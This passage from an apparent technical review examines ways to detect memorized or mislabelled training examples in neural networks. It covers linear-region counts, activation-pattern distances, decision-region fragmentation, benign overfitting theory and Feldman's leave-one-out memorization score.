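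The counts also depend on network design. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the counts around training and test images were almost indistinguishable throughout training. Batch normalization, which uses averages over the training data to rescale each unit's input, pulls the boundaries towards that data. It raised the counts and weakened the migration, and in a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet, the count kept rising. So there is no fixed count above which an example looks memorized.

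After migration, a high count probably means that an example is close to the decision boundary. The example could be a mislabelled image that the network has fitted, since the predicted class must change between it and any correctly labelled lookalikes. A badly written 4 that resembles a 9 would also be close to the boundary, even with the right label.

### Training images, test images and random points

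*Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) gives an upper limit on the number of linear regions in a ball around an input. Its algorithm calculates, layer by layer, the most that each unit's input could change within the ball. If the inputs to C units might change sign, the ball contains at most 2^C linear regions. When C is zero, the whole ball lies in one region, so the limit is exact. For larger balls, the limit becomes loose because the worst-case changes accumulate from layer to layer.

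Zhu and colleagues kept the task small because the calculation took a lot of computation. They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to tell the digit 0 from the digit 4, using 500 training images of each, shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels. They then computed the limit with r = 0.4 around 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images. One random set kept each pixel within its range in the training data, and the other used the full range from black to white. They repeated each experiment ten times.

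Over 20 epochs, the average limit first fell and then rose around all four kinds of input, while the average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. This matches the first two phases that Humayun and colleagues saw, and 20 epochs were probably too few to show the late fall. Balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points, but this is not in itself a sign of memorization, because test images followed the same course as training images, and the trend was clearer for both than for random inputs. The partition apparently becomes finer around digits in general, as He and colleagues' redundancy ratios also suggested.

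Zhu and colleagues proposed, as future work, searching the input space for balls with as many regions as possible, hoping these would lead to backdoor triggers or adversarial examples.

### What random labels do to the average

In the most direct test of memorization in this work, Humayun and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 to 60,000 MNIST images with random labels. With more images to memorize, the rising phase became longer and the migration started later. With correct labels, adding data had the opposite effect, and the migration started earlier. The need to memorize therefore changes how the partition develops, at least in these networks.

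These runs don't show that a memorized example stands out from its neighbours. All the labels were random, so there were no correctly labelled examples to compare with. The curves also show averages, over 1,000 training images in the MNIST experiments, which can hide a few unusual cases. Suppose 990 images have a count of 50 and ten memorized ones have a count of 100. The average is 50.5, the same as in a network where half the images have a count of 50, half have a count of 51, and none stand out. The confidence bands around the curves don't reveal unusual images either, because they show the uncertainty of the average rather than the spread between images.

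The reverse error is also possible, because a handful of examples could have extreme counts even when the average barely differs between training and test images, as in the convolutional networks. The algorithm produces a count for every image before averaging, so one could compare the individual counts in a network trained on mostly correct labels and a few random ones. Neither Humayun and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report such a comparison.

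### Hamming distance between activation patterns

The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of units that are on for one input and off for the other. The graded version of the test for single-point regions ranks examples by the Hamming distance from their activation pattern to the nearest other pattern.

*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) shows what this distance means in a simple setting. The network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the biases. Each unit's boundary is then a hyperplane, and the Hamming distance counts the hyperplanes that separate the two inputs. Before training, the expected fraction of differing bits is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the inputs after adding one constant coordinate to each. When φ is 18 degrees, about 10% of the bits differ. At this stage, a large distance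 to every other pattern only means that an input looks unusual.

The distance also limits how quickly training can pull two predictions apart. For a network with m units and output f, Chaudhari and Moura prove that

|d/dt [f(x) − f(x′)]| ≤ (c/m) · d_H(x, x′) · Σᵢ|rᵢ|,

where d_H is the Hamming distance, c is a constant and rᵢ is the current error on training example i. Take two nearly identical photographs of deer, one of them labelled "horse". If their patterns differ in only a few bits, the two outputs can separate only slowly, unless more units switch. If the patterns are the same, the difference between the outputs cannot change at all.

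A related result bears on the meaning of isolation. As long as no unit switches for any training example, this kind of training can fit every possible set of targets only if the examples' patterns are linearly independent. That requires every pattern to be different. In this setting, separate patterns for all the examples are a precondition for fitting arbitrary labels, so they cannot reveal which labels the network had to memorize. (When the weights change as well, two inputs in the same region can still receive different updates.)

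Chaudhari and Moura tested whether training changes the patterns of training inputs more than those of other inputs, using 30 training inputs, 500 test inputs and a smooth target function. Training changed 12.5% of the bits in an average training input's pattern with 256 units and 1.4% with 16,384 units. The fractions for test inputs were almost the same at every width, so there was no sign that training affects the patterns of training inputs more, though the experiment included no wrong labels.

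In deeper networks, Hamming distance is a less reliable guide to position. A straight line crosses a hyperplane at most once, but it can cross a bent boundary twice, which switches the unit and then switches it back. Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) call this effect folding and measure it in *The Space Between*. They follow the patterns along a line between two inputs, divide the greatest Hamming distance from the starting pattern by the total number of bit changes, and subtract the result from 1. For the patterns 000, 111 and 001, the greatest distance is 3 and the total is 3 + 2 = 5, so the folding is 0.4. The last pattern differs from the first in only one bit, despite the five bit changes between them. Similarly, a mislabelled example could have a pattern close to that of a distant example in another class, and a search for the nearest pattern would then not show how finely the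 network divides the space around the mislabelled example.

Current work uses these distances mainly to find unfamiliar inputs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) groups the training examples of each class by the similarity of their patterns and records the range of internal values in each group. A new input that falls outside too many of these ranges is probably unlike the training data. For convolutional networks, the method replaces the exact patterns with the fraction of image positions at which each filter is on, because a small shift of the image would change many individual bits. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, it scored an image from a very different dataset above a CIFAR-10 image about 94% of the time, compared with about 91% for more similar datasets.

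The method uses the training set as its standard of what is normal, which is nearly the reverse of finding memorized examples. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that one may first remove training examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. A mislabeled example would pass this filter if the network had memorized the wrong label and predicted it confidently, and the example could then widen the range of its group.

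### Compressing the activations of one class

Another approach is to measure how much the activations within a class vary. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) reason that a layer acts as a single linear map on a batch of images if the same units are on for all of them. A network that has learned a shared pattern should come close to this in its later layers for images of one class, while one that has memorized each image separately should need more varied activations.

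Exact on-or-off states are sensitive to noise, so Collins and colleagues measure the variety by compressing the activations. They run 50 images of one class through the network and collect a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per image (or per position in each image, for a convolutional layer). They then replace A with the closest product UV of two matrices without negative entries, where U has only k columns. They run the rest of the network on UV and record its accuracy. Repeating this for different values of k gives a curve of accuracy against k, and the area under it is the score. If the images activate the layer in similar ways, a small k preserves the accuracy and the score is high.

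They tested this on 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten at each of several levels of label randomization. All fitted their training labels perfectly. In the later layers, networks with more random labels were much more sensitive to compression. The early layers behaved alike whether or not some of the labels were random, which fits the finding of Du and colleagues that memorized answers take over late in the computation. But networks trained only on random labels differed in earlier layers too.

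The score also worked without random labels. Across 96 networks trained with different settings, it correlated at −0.82 with the gap between training and test performance. In the three training runs that Collins and colleagues plot, the score peaked at nearly the same time as test error reached its lowest point, so it could be used to decide when to stop training.

The method scores a layer's response to a whole batch, so it can compare networks, layers or classes but does not identify individual examples. In a standard network trained on ImageNet, classes with higher scores tended to have higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.78 over 50 classes. But one misclassified image in a batch of 50 changes the accuracy by only two percentage points, and any of the 50 could be the cause. Finding the row of A that the compression reproduces worst might not isolate a mislabelled image, because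 a rare, correctly labelled one might be just as hard to reproduce.

### Networks without exact linear regions

Many current networks, including most language models, do not use the ReLU. A common replacement is the GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, so the network's function has no exact linear regions. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text or image, also prevents exact linear regions. It multiplies values computed from the input by weights also computed from the input, so the result is not affine even when every unit keeps its sign.

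Lewandowski and colleagues define activation patterns for GELU and similar functions by writing 1 for a positive output and 0 otherwise, and they note that the resulting groups of inputs are no longer linear regions. Hamming distances and sign-change counts can still be computed, but a sign change is less informative because the slope changes gradually. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of a GELU rises only from about 0.42 to 0.58 between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1 and completes the change over roughly the range from −2 to 2. The network may therefore treat two inputs on either side of such a boundary almost identically.

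Even so, Humayun and colleagues saw similar phases in the averages for fully connected GELU networks on MNIST. A transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) showed the same late migration. In a small 12-layer GPT-style model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, the late fall in local complexity began before test accuracy peaked. For the transformers, they counted sign changes in the fully connected layers and left out the attention weights. These results support using the averaged measure outside ReLU networks, but they don't identify memorized passages.

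Other definitions don't use boundaries. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026), which studies image generators, defines local complexity as how fast the direction of greatest change in the output rotates as the input moves away from a point. This is zero inside a linear region of a ReLU network, so the definition is a reasonable extension of the older idea to smooth functions. But it doesn't measure changes in the size of the slope, so it would not detect the one-dimensional bump. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) reviews the Linear Mapping Number, a measure of a network's complexity that extends the idea of linear regions to any activation function.

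The discrete inputs of language models raise another difficulty, since the points x ± rv around a word's internal representation do not correspond to any words. A training passage also has a separate activation pattern at every position. A detector would have to combine these patterns into one score, and common phrases could easily hide the few positions where the model has memorized text that appeared only once in training.

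## Decision regions around mislabelled examples

A network's function can bend at the boundary between two linear regions without changing the prediction. Decision regions are defined by predictions, so a memorized wrong label must show up in them. Suppose a network has fitted a photograph of a deer labelled "horse" and classifies similar deer correctly. Its class scores vary continuously with the input, so "horse" has the highest score at the photograph and at every input close enough to it. The prediction must change back somewhere between those inputs and each correctly classified deer. The photograph therefore sits in a patch of "horse" among inputs that the network classifies as deer.

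Suppose a network has memorized a photograph of a deer mislabelled "horse". The surrounding patch of inputs that it also classifies as "horse" can vary in size. Let g be the gap between the "horse" score and the next-highest score at the photograph, and suppose the lead of "horse" over any other class shrinks by at most L per unit of distance. The patch then extends at least g/L in every direction, so it can be narrow only if the lead is small or can shrink quickly. Correctly classified deer photographs limit how far the patch can extend towards them.

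In the bump network from the first section, the red patch around the mislabelled point is about 0.27 long. It could instead stretch from just above 1.5 to just below 2.5, and the network would still fit all sixteen training points. If new inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, about 3% of them fall in the narrow patch and about 12% in the wide one. The network has memorized the same label in both cases, but the wide patch causes more errors and has no sharp edge near the point.

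### Counting regions on a plane

An image classifier's input space has too many dimensions to map in full, so Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, examined flat slices of it. Their fragmentation score works like this:

1. Pick three training images. They determine a plane.
2. Classify a grid of points on the part of the plane around the three images.
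3. Count the connected regions of constant predicted class. Two separate patches of "horse" count as two.
4. Repeat for many triplets of images (they used 1,000) and average the counts.

The planes have to pass through real images to be informative. On planes through images with shuffled pixels, the decision regions were large and smooth. The count of patches covers only the plane, so patches that are separate there may connect outside it. The grid can also miss a patch smaller than its spacing.

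Somepalli and colleagues used the fragmentation score to study double descent. As a network gets wider, its error on new images often falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Label noise makes the peak much more pronounced. The team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed to random wrong ones, and varied the width from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size. Test error peaked at width 10, where fragmentation also peaked sharply. With clean labels, they still detected a peak in fragmentation around width 7.

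Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, confirmed this with simpler convolutional networks. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, drew 500 triplets of images, each from a single class, and classified 2,500 points on the plane through each triplet. Fragmentation again peaked near the interpolation threshold and was higher with the wrong labels than without them. It was very low before training, and during training it tracked the error on held-out images. Fragmentation also decreased from layer to layer on planes through the three images' internal representations. Large weights don't seem to cause the peak, because the overall size of the weights changed smoothly with network width, including at the peak.

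### Fragments that no label needs

Somepalli and colleagues argued against reading the fragmentation score as a rough count of memorized labels. The wide networks also fitted almost all the wrong labels, but with far fewer fragments, so most of the fragments at the threshold were not needed to fit anything. A patch around a fitted wrong label would also have to reappear in every run that fits it. But when they retrained networks on the same labels from different initial weights, the decision regions agreed poorly near the threshold, although they agreed well for very narrow and very wide networks.

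*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a related instability. Predictions on artificially generated images differed more often between repeated training runs when the training labels contained more noise.

Another reason not to count fragments as memorized examples is geometric. A plane through three photographs almost never contains a fourth training photograph, so a fragment away from the three images usually contains no training example. It may be the edge of a patch around a mislabelled image off the plane or an accident of the training run, and the count doesn't distinguish the two.

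### Number of regions or area

Mouton and colleagues also measured how much of each plane the stray regions cover. Foreign-region coverage is the share of the plane's area in regions that contain none of the three images. Foreign-class coverage is the share that the network assigns to a class other than those of the three images.

A plane with more decision regions can have a smaller foreign area, which is the share of grid points assigned to a different class from the images that define the plane. Suppose a plane through three deer images has 2,500 grid points, with 500 in a single "bird" region and the rest in one "deer" region. It has two regions and a foreign area of 20%. A second plane of the same size has ten separate "bird" regions of five points each within one large "deer" region, so it has 11 regions but a foreign area of only 2%.

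Mouton and colleagues compared two measures, the number of regions and foreign-class coverage, on a public benchmark with eight sets of trained image classifiers. The task is to rank the networks in each set by the gap between their training and test performance, using only the training data. The rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and −1 if it is reversed. Averaged over the eight sets, it was 0.49 for the number of regions and 0.60 for foreign-class coverage, which did better in six of the sets. In one set neither measure was useful, with correlations of −0.23 and 0.02. Measuring in the last hidden layer instead of the input space reduced both averages to about 0.2.

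Area is the better guide to how well a network generalizes, but it is no better at finding memorized examples and may be worse. Foreign-region coverage leaves out any patch that contains one of the three images. If one of those images has a wrong label that the network has fitted, the measure therefore leaves out the patch that memorization created around it.

### Large networks fit wrong labels smoothly

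The decision regions around mislabelled images change with the network's width. In Somepalli and colleagues' plots, mislabelled images lay very close to the edge of their regions at width 10, so the network had only just fitted them. At width 64, they lay near the middle of larger, smoother regions.

To check this beyond a few plots, Somepalli and colleagues measured each image's margin, the average distance to the edge of its decision region along ten random directions. From width 10 upwards, the median margin grew, even among mislabelled images alone. Test error fell over the same widths, although the wrong patches were expanding. They took this as further evidence that the error peak comes mainly from the unnecessary fragments.

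Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, studied the surroundings of training images in more detail. They trained convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, for 4,000 epochs and without any explicit regularization. From each training image, they followed several paths along which the image gradually loses its fine detail. Along these paths they recorded:

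- how often the network still predicted the training label;
- the loss with respect to that label, which is low where the network predicts it confidently;
- how steeply the loss changed with the input, and how strongly it curved.

If the training label is wrong, a low and flat loss means that the network confidently predicts the wrong class all around the image.

Both steepness and curvature peaked at the interpolation threshold, which was at width 15 here, and the peaks were higher around noisy labels. Both dropped quickly in wider networks. The largest networks confidently predicted the wrong labels over long stretches of the paths, and the loss around those images was nearly flat. Longer training had a similar effect in networks beyond the threshold, where steepness rose and then fell over the epochs. Loss curvature can also be used separately to score single examples.

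ResNet-18 networks trained with data augmentation and batch normalization showed the same trends, but on the longest paths they predicted the training labels less reliably and the loss was sharper. Because the paths stay close to the original photograph, they show only that the network gives the wrong label to slightly degraded copies of it, not that it gives this label to other deer.

A smooth loss around the training images helps a network generalize only where the labels are correct. Gamba and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in 20 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. As the networks grew, test error fell a second time, as usual, for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones, although the loss became smooth around the training images of both. When they randomized every label in CIFAR-10, large networks still fitted the labels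 smoothly, but their test accuracy stayed near chance.

A mislabelled example can lose its sharp isolation while the network still predicts the wrong label. The label is then still memorized in Feldman's sense. A detector that relies on a nearby decision boundary or a steep loss should get its strongest signal at the interpolation threshold and a weaker one in the wide networks that people normally use. Local complexity has a similar weakness because it depends on how long the network has trained.

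### When narrow spikes make overfitting harmless

A common explanation of how a network can fit wrong labels and still predict well is that its function follows the true pattern nearly everywhere, with a very narrow spike at each noisy point. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is possible for regression, where the labels are numbers with random noise added. They keep the number of input dimensions d fixed and call overfitting benign if the error on new inputs approaches the best achievable value as the number of training points n grows, even though the function fits every noisy label.

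Their construction uses kernel regression, which predicts a value at x by adding up contributions from the training points, weighted by their similarity to x:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ aᵢ S((x − xᵢ)/γ).

K is a smooth similarity function. S is 1 at zero and falls off quickly, so it adds a spike of relative height ρ and width γ at every training point. If the spikes are too narrow to overlap, the prediction at training point j is Σᵢ aᵢ K(xⱼ, xᵢ) + ρaⱼ. Setting this equal to the noisy label yⱼ gives the same coefficients as ridge regression, a standard method designed to leave some of the noise unfitted. The sum is the ridge prediction, and the spike height ρaⱼ is the difference between the label yⱼ and that prediction.

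For this to work as n grows, ρ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that nρ⁴ still goes to infinity. The width γ must shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/d), which is roughly the distance between the closest two of n random points. The proof also requires that K can approximate any continuous function, that the labels have finite variance, and that the inputs aren't too concentrated around any one point. For example, with 1,000 points on a line of length 1, a width of n^(−2) is a millionth, and all the spikes together cover about a thousandth of the line.

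Haas and colleagues also proved a converse. If a function fits the training data better than the true pattern does, by a fixed fraction of the noise, and its derivatives are not much larger overall than those of the smoothest function through all the points, then its error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however much data there is. (The theorem measures derivatives with a Sobolev norm, and assumes Gaussian noise, a smooth target and inputs spread over the whole domain.) A function without steep spikes can't return quickly to the true pattern after fitting a noisy point. With n training points, each one distorts the function over a volume of about 1/n, and the n volumes add up to a constant share of the space.

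Infinitely wide ReLU networks, in a training regime that amounts to kernel regression, do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension. Adding a small, high-frequency wave to the activation function can make the overfitting benign. Haas and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 20,000 units on 15 noisy points on a circle, replacing relu(z) with approximately relu(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4). This network fitted all the points and still predicted almost as well as possible, while an ordinary ReLU network overfitted in a way that harmed its predictions.

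Removing the wave from the trained network while keeping its weights left a function close to the true pattern. Memorized noise would be easy to find in such a network, but ordinary networks have no such removable part. With the wave removed, the drop in output at each training point would show how much of its label came from a spike.

### Wide patches in many dimensions

The smooth fits that Gamba and colleagues found don't contradict this theory, because it concerns regression with a growing amount of data in a fixed number of dimensions, while they trained classifiers on 50,000 images with thousands of pixel values each. Their large networks still lost accuracy around mislabelled images, but higher accuracy around correctly labelled ones made up for the loss.

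Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, show how much the effect of mislabelled examples depends on the input dimension. They study ReLU classifiers with one hidden layer on a task where the true class is the same everywhere and each training label is flipped with probability p. With inputs on a line and plenty of data, the error on clean labels lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p, so it never disappears. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring flipped points, because the network must predict the wrong class somewhere between them.

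For inputs on a sphere whose dimension grows fast enough with the number of training points, the clean error instead falls exponentially towards zero as the dimension increases. The proof assumes that training ends close to the solution with the largest margin and that the network has bias terms, without which overfitting can be catastrophic. In experiments, Kornowski and colleagues saw a gradual change between the two extremes.

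A wide patch may do little damage in many dimensions because its volume can still be relatively small. Halving a ball's radius reduces its area to a quarter in two dimensions, but reduces its volume to less than a millionth in twenty. A mislabelled point can therefore be far from the edge of its patch while the patch contains almost no other data. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the theorem doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless for them.

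### How far a mislabelled image moves inside the network

All the layers together produce the decision region around a mislabelled example in input space. If a deer image is labelled "horse", its internal representation may stay close to those of other deer until the last layer, or earlier layers may already have moved it close to those of horses.

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) used the last hidden layer to find the correctly labelled training images most similar to each mislabelled one, then took a majority vote of their classes. In wide, fully connected networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, the vote gave the true class nearly every time. In wide convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it did so about 60% of the time. In ResNet-18 networks, that share fell to zero at the interpolation threshold and stayed there, because the most similar images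 now belonged to the assigned wrong class.

More recent work supports the first pattern for simple networks. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained with and without noisy labels. They found each test image's nearest neighbour in one network's representation and checked how near that neighbour was in the other's. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer gave nearly the same neighbours with clean labels as with moderate noise. The noise instead affected the ten class scores computed from that layer. This fits the addition experiments of Du and colleagues, where memorized answers also took over late in the network.

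But Umar and colleagues used only a network with one hidden layer and a plain convolutional network, not a ResNet, where Gu and colleagues saw the images move earlier. They also measured test images, and a handful of mislabelled training images could move a long way without changing the neighbours of most test images. When every label was random, though, a classifier built on the hidden layer performed worse than one built on random, untrained features.

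### Loops among the activations

In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of label noise in the shape of the activations. They treated each image's last-hidden-layer activations as a point and connected every pair of points closer than a chosen distance. As this distance increases, loops form and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it stays open, and adding up the persistence of all loops gives a single number for the whole set of points.

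They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 25% or 50% of the labels at random, with eight training runs for each setting. Within each network, they compared 300 training images whose labels had changed with 300 whose labels had not. They found no difference at epoch 10. At epoch 50, total persistence was 1.29 times as high for the mislabelled images when 25% of the labels had been redrawn, and 1.37 times as high when 50% had. The difference remained in measures that ignore overall scale, so larger activations alone do not explain it.

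At epoch 50, the networks gave only 7 to 11% of the mislabelled images their wrong training label and still gave 71 to 79% their original one. The noisy labels had changed how the networks represented these images before the networks learned to predict those labels, so for most of the images the change wasn't a sign of a memorized label.

The loops may not be essential. Sun and colleagues generated artificial points from normal distributions with the same spread as each class, and measured how far the persistence of the real data exceeded that of the artificial points. This excess did not differ detectably between the mislabelled and correctly labelled images. The groups also contained different mixes of classes. The average size of the activations was better than persistence in most respects for estimating how much noise a training set contained, with an average R² of 0.936 against 0.908.

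The loops also do not show which labels are wrong. In an artificial two-class task, flipping labels near the class boundary increased persistence, but over 20 runs the most persistent loop contained no more flipped points than expected by chance. Sun and colleagues warn against filtering data by persistence alone, since this could remove valid examples, including ones from underrepresented groups.

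### Scores for networks and scores for images

Some of these methods could rank individual training images, while others produce a number only for a network or a group.

| Measurement | Computed on | Could it rank single images? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation and foreign area | planes through three images | no |
| Margin in random directions | each image | yes |
| Steepness and curvature of the loss along paths | each image | yes |
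| Vote of neighbours in the last hidden layer | each image | yes |
| Agreement of neighbours between networks | a set of test images | no |
| Persistence of loops | a group of images | no |

Somepalli et al. and Gamba et al. report medians or averages for the margin and loss measurements, which don't show how well the scores separate mislabelled images from the rest. Suppose a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and averages 1.5 for mislabelled images and 1 for the others. If 10% of the images are mislabelled and one flags every score above 2, only about 18% of the flagged images are mislabelled. That is better than the 10% expected from flagging at random, but the rest have correct labels and could easily include rare examples.

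The neighbour vote comes closest to identifying individual mislabelled examples. Gu and colleagues knew which labels they had changed, and let only correctly labelled images vote. Without that knowledge, one could let all the training images vote and flag each image whose label differs from the result. With 10 or 20% random label noise, the correct labels would usually still win. This should work well in the fully connected networks, where mislabelled digits stay among digits of their true class. In the wide ResNet-18 networks, it would probably miss nearly all the wrong labels, because the mislabelled images have moved among images of their assigned class, and the vote there would match the wrong label.

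## Retraining with and without an example

All the measurements so far test a finished network for traces of an example. A more direct method is to train again without the example and check whether the network still predicts its label. Feldman's memorization score measures this. It doesn't use activation patterns or regions, so researchers can check the geometric detectors against it, but a good estimate requires training hundreds or thousands of networks.

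### The memorization score

Take a training set S and its i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Feldman defines the score as

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without example i).

Here h is the trained network. It differs from run to run even on the same data, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A score near 1 means networks almost always predict the example's label after training with the example and almost never after training without it. A score near 0 usually means the other examples are enough for networks to predict the label. Feldman counts a label as memorized if its score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

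Leaving an example out of training turns it into a test example. The average score over a training set therefore equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. If networks fit every training image and classify 76% of new images correctly, the average score is about 0.24.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues from this link that the score really measures generalization. When a network fits all its training data, the first probability is 1, so the score is the error rate on the example when it is left out. On CIFAR-100, the paper found no correlation between the score and its own measure of memorization, which is how accurately a network can predict a random label attached to each example. The objection is partly fair. A high score shows that the network learned the label from the example itself, but it doesn't show how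 the network stores the label or how much capacity that takes.

### Why a learner may have to memorize rare examples

Feldman's argument for memorizing rare examples applies when an example is the only one from its subpopulation in the training data and its label can't be inferred from the rest. If the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, new inputs from it will appear often enough for memorizing the example to be useful. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the example has little benefit, but a learner can't distinguish the two cases from a single example.

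Feldman calculates the cost of skipping such examples. If a subpopulation has frequency α, the probability of drawing it exactly once in n tries is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once is then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

When a training example is the only one from its subpopulation, τ₁ is the chance that the next input comes from that same subpopulation. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of these lone examples that it gets wrong.

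This accounts for the loss of 7 percentage points in his illustration with 50,000 samples. The frequencies there are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which makes τ₁ about 0.47/n, or roughly one in 100,000. That is small for a single example, but about 8,500 samples are each the only one of its type. With ten classes, a learner that guesses their labels gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds 7,650 times 0.47/50,000, or about 0.07, to its error rate.

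The argument extends to some wrong labels. If a lone example's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should still memorize it, although the expected benefit is smaller. But if a deer is labelled "horse" among hundreds of correctly labelled deer, memorizing that label is unnecessary and can do harm, because the learner can infer the right one from the other deer.

Feldman also points to differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the resulting network and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. In experiments he cites, private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the same models without privacy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it reached 82.7% instead of 92.8%. These drops fit the theory, but private training also adds noise, which could lower accuracy for other reasons.

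How widely the argument applies depends on the data. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes later proofs that, for some natural problems, every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. It also describes results in which more data gradually reduces the need to memorize. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that one information-theoretic proof of this kind assumes extreme data in which lone examples are central.

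Memorizing a single example may help a network with inputs that are not close copies of it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the numbers shown in three images. Most images were MNIST digits, but some were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and each kind of character appeared in training exactly once. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining the results could handle new inputs with two of these characters, as long as the networks had memorized the training data. They did much worse when strong weight decay had kept them from memorizing it.

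### Estimating the score from random subsets

Computing the score directly is hopeless for a large dataset. To estimate it to within a standard deviation of 0.1, one needs on the order of 100 training runs without each example, which comes to five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use each run for every example at once:

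1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each with 70% of the examples.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each example, find how often the networks that trained on it predict its label.
4. Find how often the remaining networks predict its label, and subtract.

Suppose 70 of 100 networks trained on a particular image. If 68 of those 70 predict its label, and 3 of the other 30 do, the score is 68/70 − 3/30 = 0.97 − 0.10, or about 0.87. The standard error is about 0.06, and nearly all of it comes from the 30 networks that did not train on the image. With 4,000 networks and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

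Using subsets changes the meaning of the score slightly. If a network predicts the labels of two near-duplicates correctly whenever it has trained on at least one of them, removing one from the full training set makes no difference, so Feldman's original score is 0. But about 30% of the networks that did not train on the first copy did not train on the second either. These networks mispredict the first copy's label, so the estimated score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With three near-duplicates, it would be 0.3² = 0.09. Smaller subsets make the effect stronger. If each subset held 25% of the data, a pair of near-duplicates would score 0.75.

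### Which images score high

Feldman and Zhang applied the method to MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet50 for the other two. Training one ImageNet network took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, so training all 2,000 took roughly 800,000 GPU-hours.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more, and 36% of the CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where each digit has thousands of similar examples. Many images that scored near 0, in classes such as "bobsled" and "bee", were clearly typical, while those near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. The score therefore picks out both rare examples and labelling errors, as the theory predicts, without distinguishing between them.

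Training on ImageNet without the 32% of images that scored at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy, so the network loses little without them. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, partly because the high-scoring group also contains outliers and mislabeled images, which don't help the network classify new ones.

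To find the useful memorized images, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training image on each test image. They again compared networks trained with and without the training image, but this time had them predict the test image's label instead of the training image's. This took no further training because they could reuse the same networks. They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

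| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs.

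For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. This result supports the long-tail argument much more strongly than the removal experiment on ImageNet does, because it shows that memorizing these images helps almost exclusively with a few test images that resemble them.

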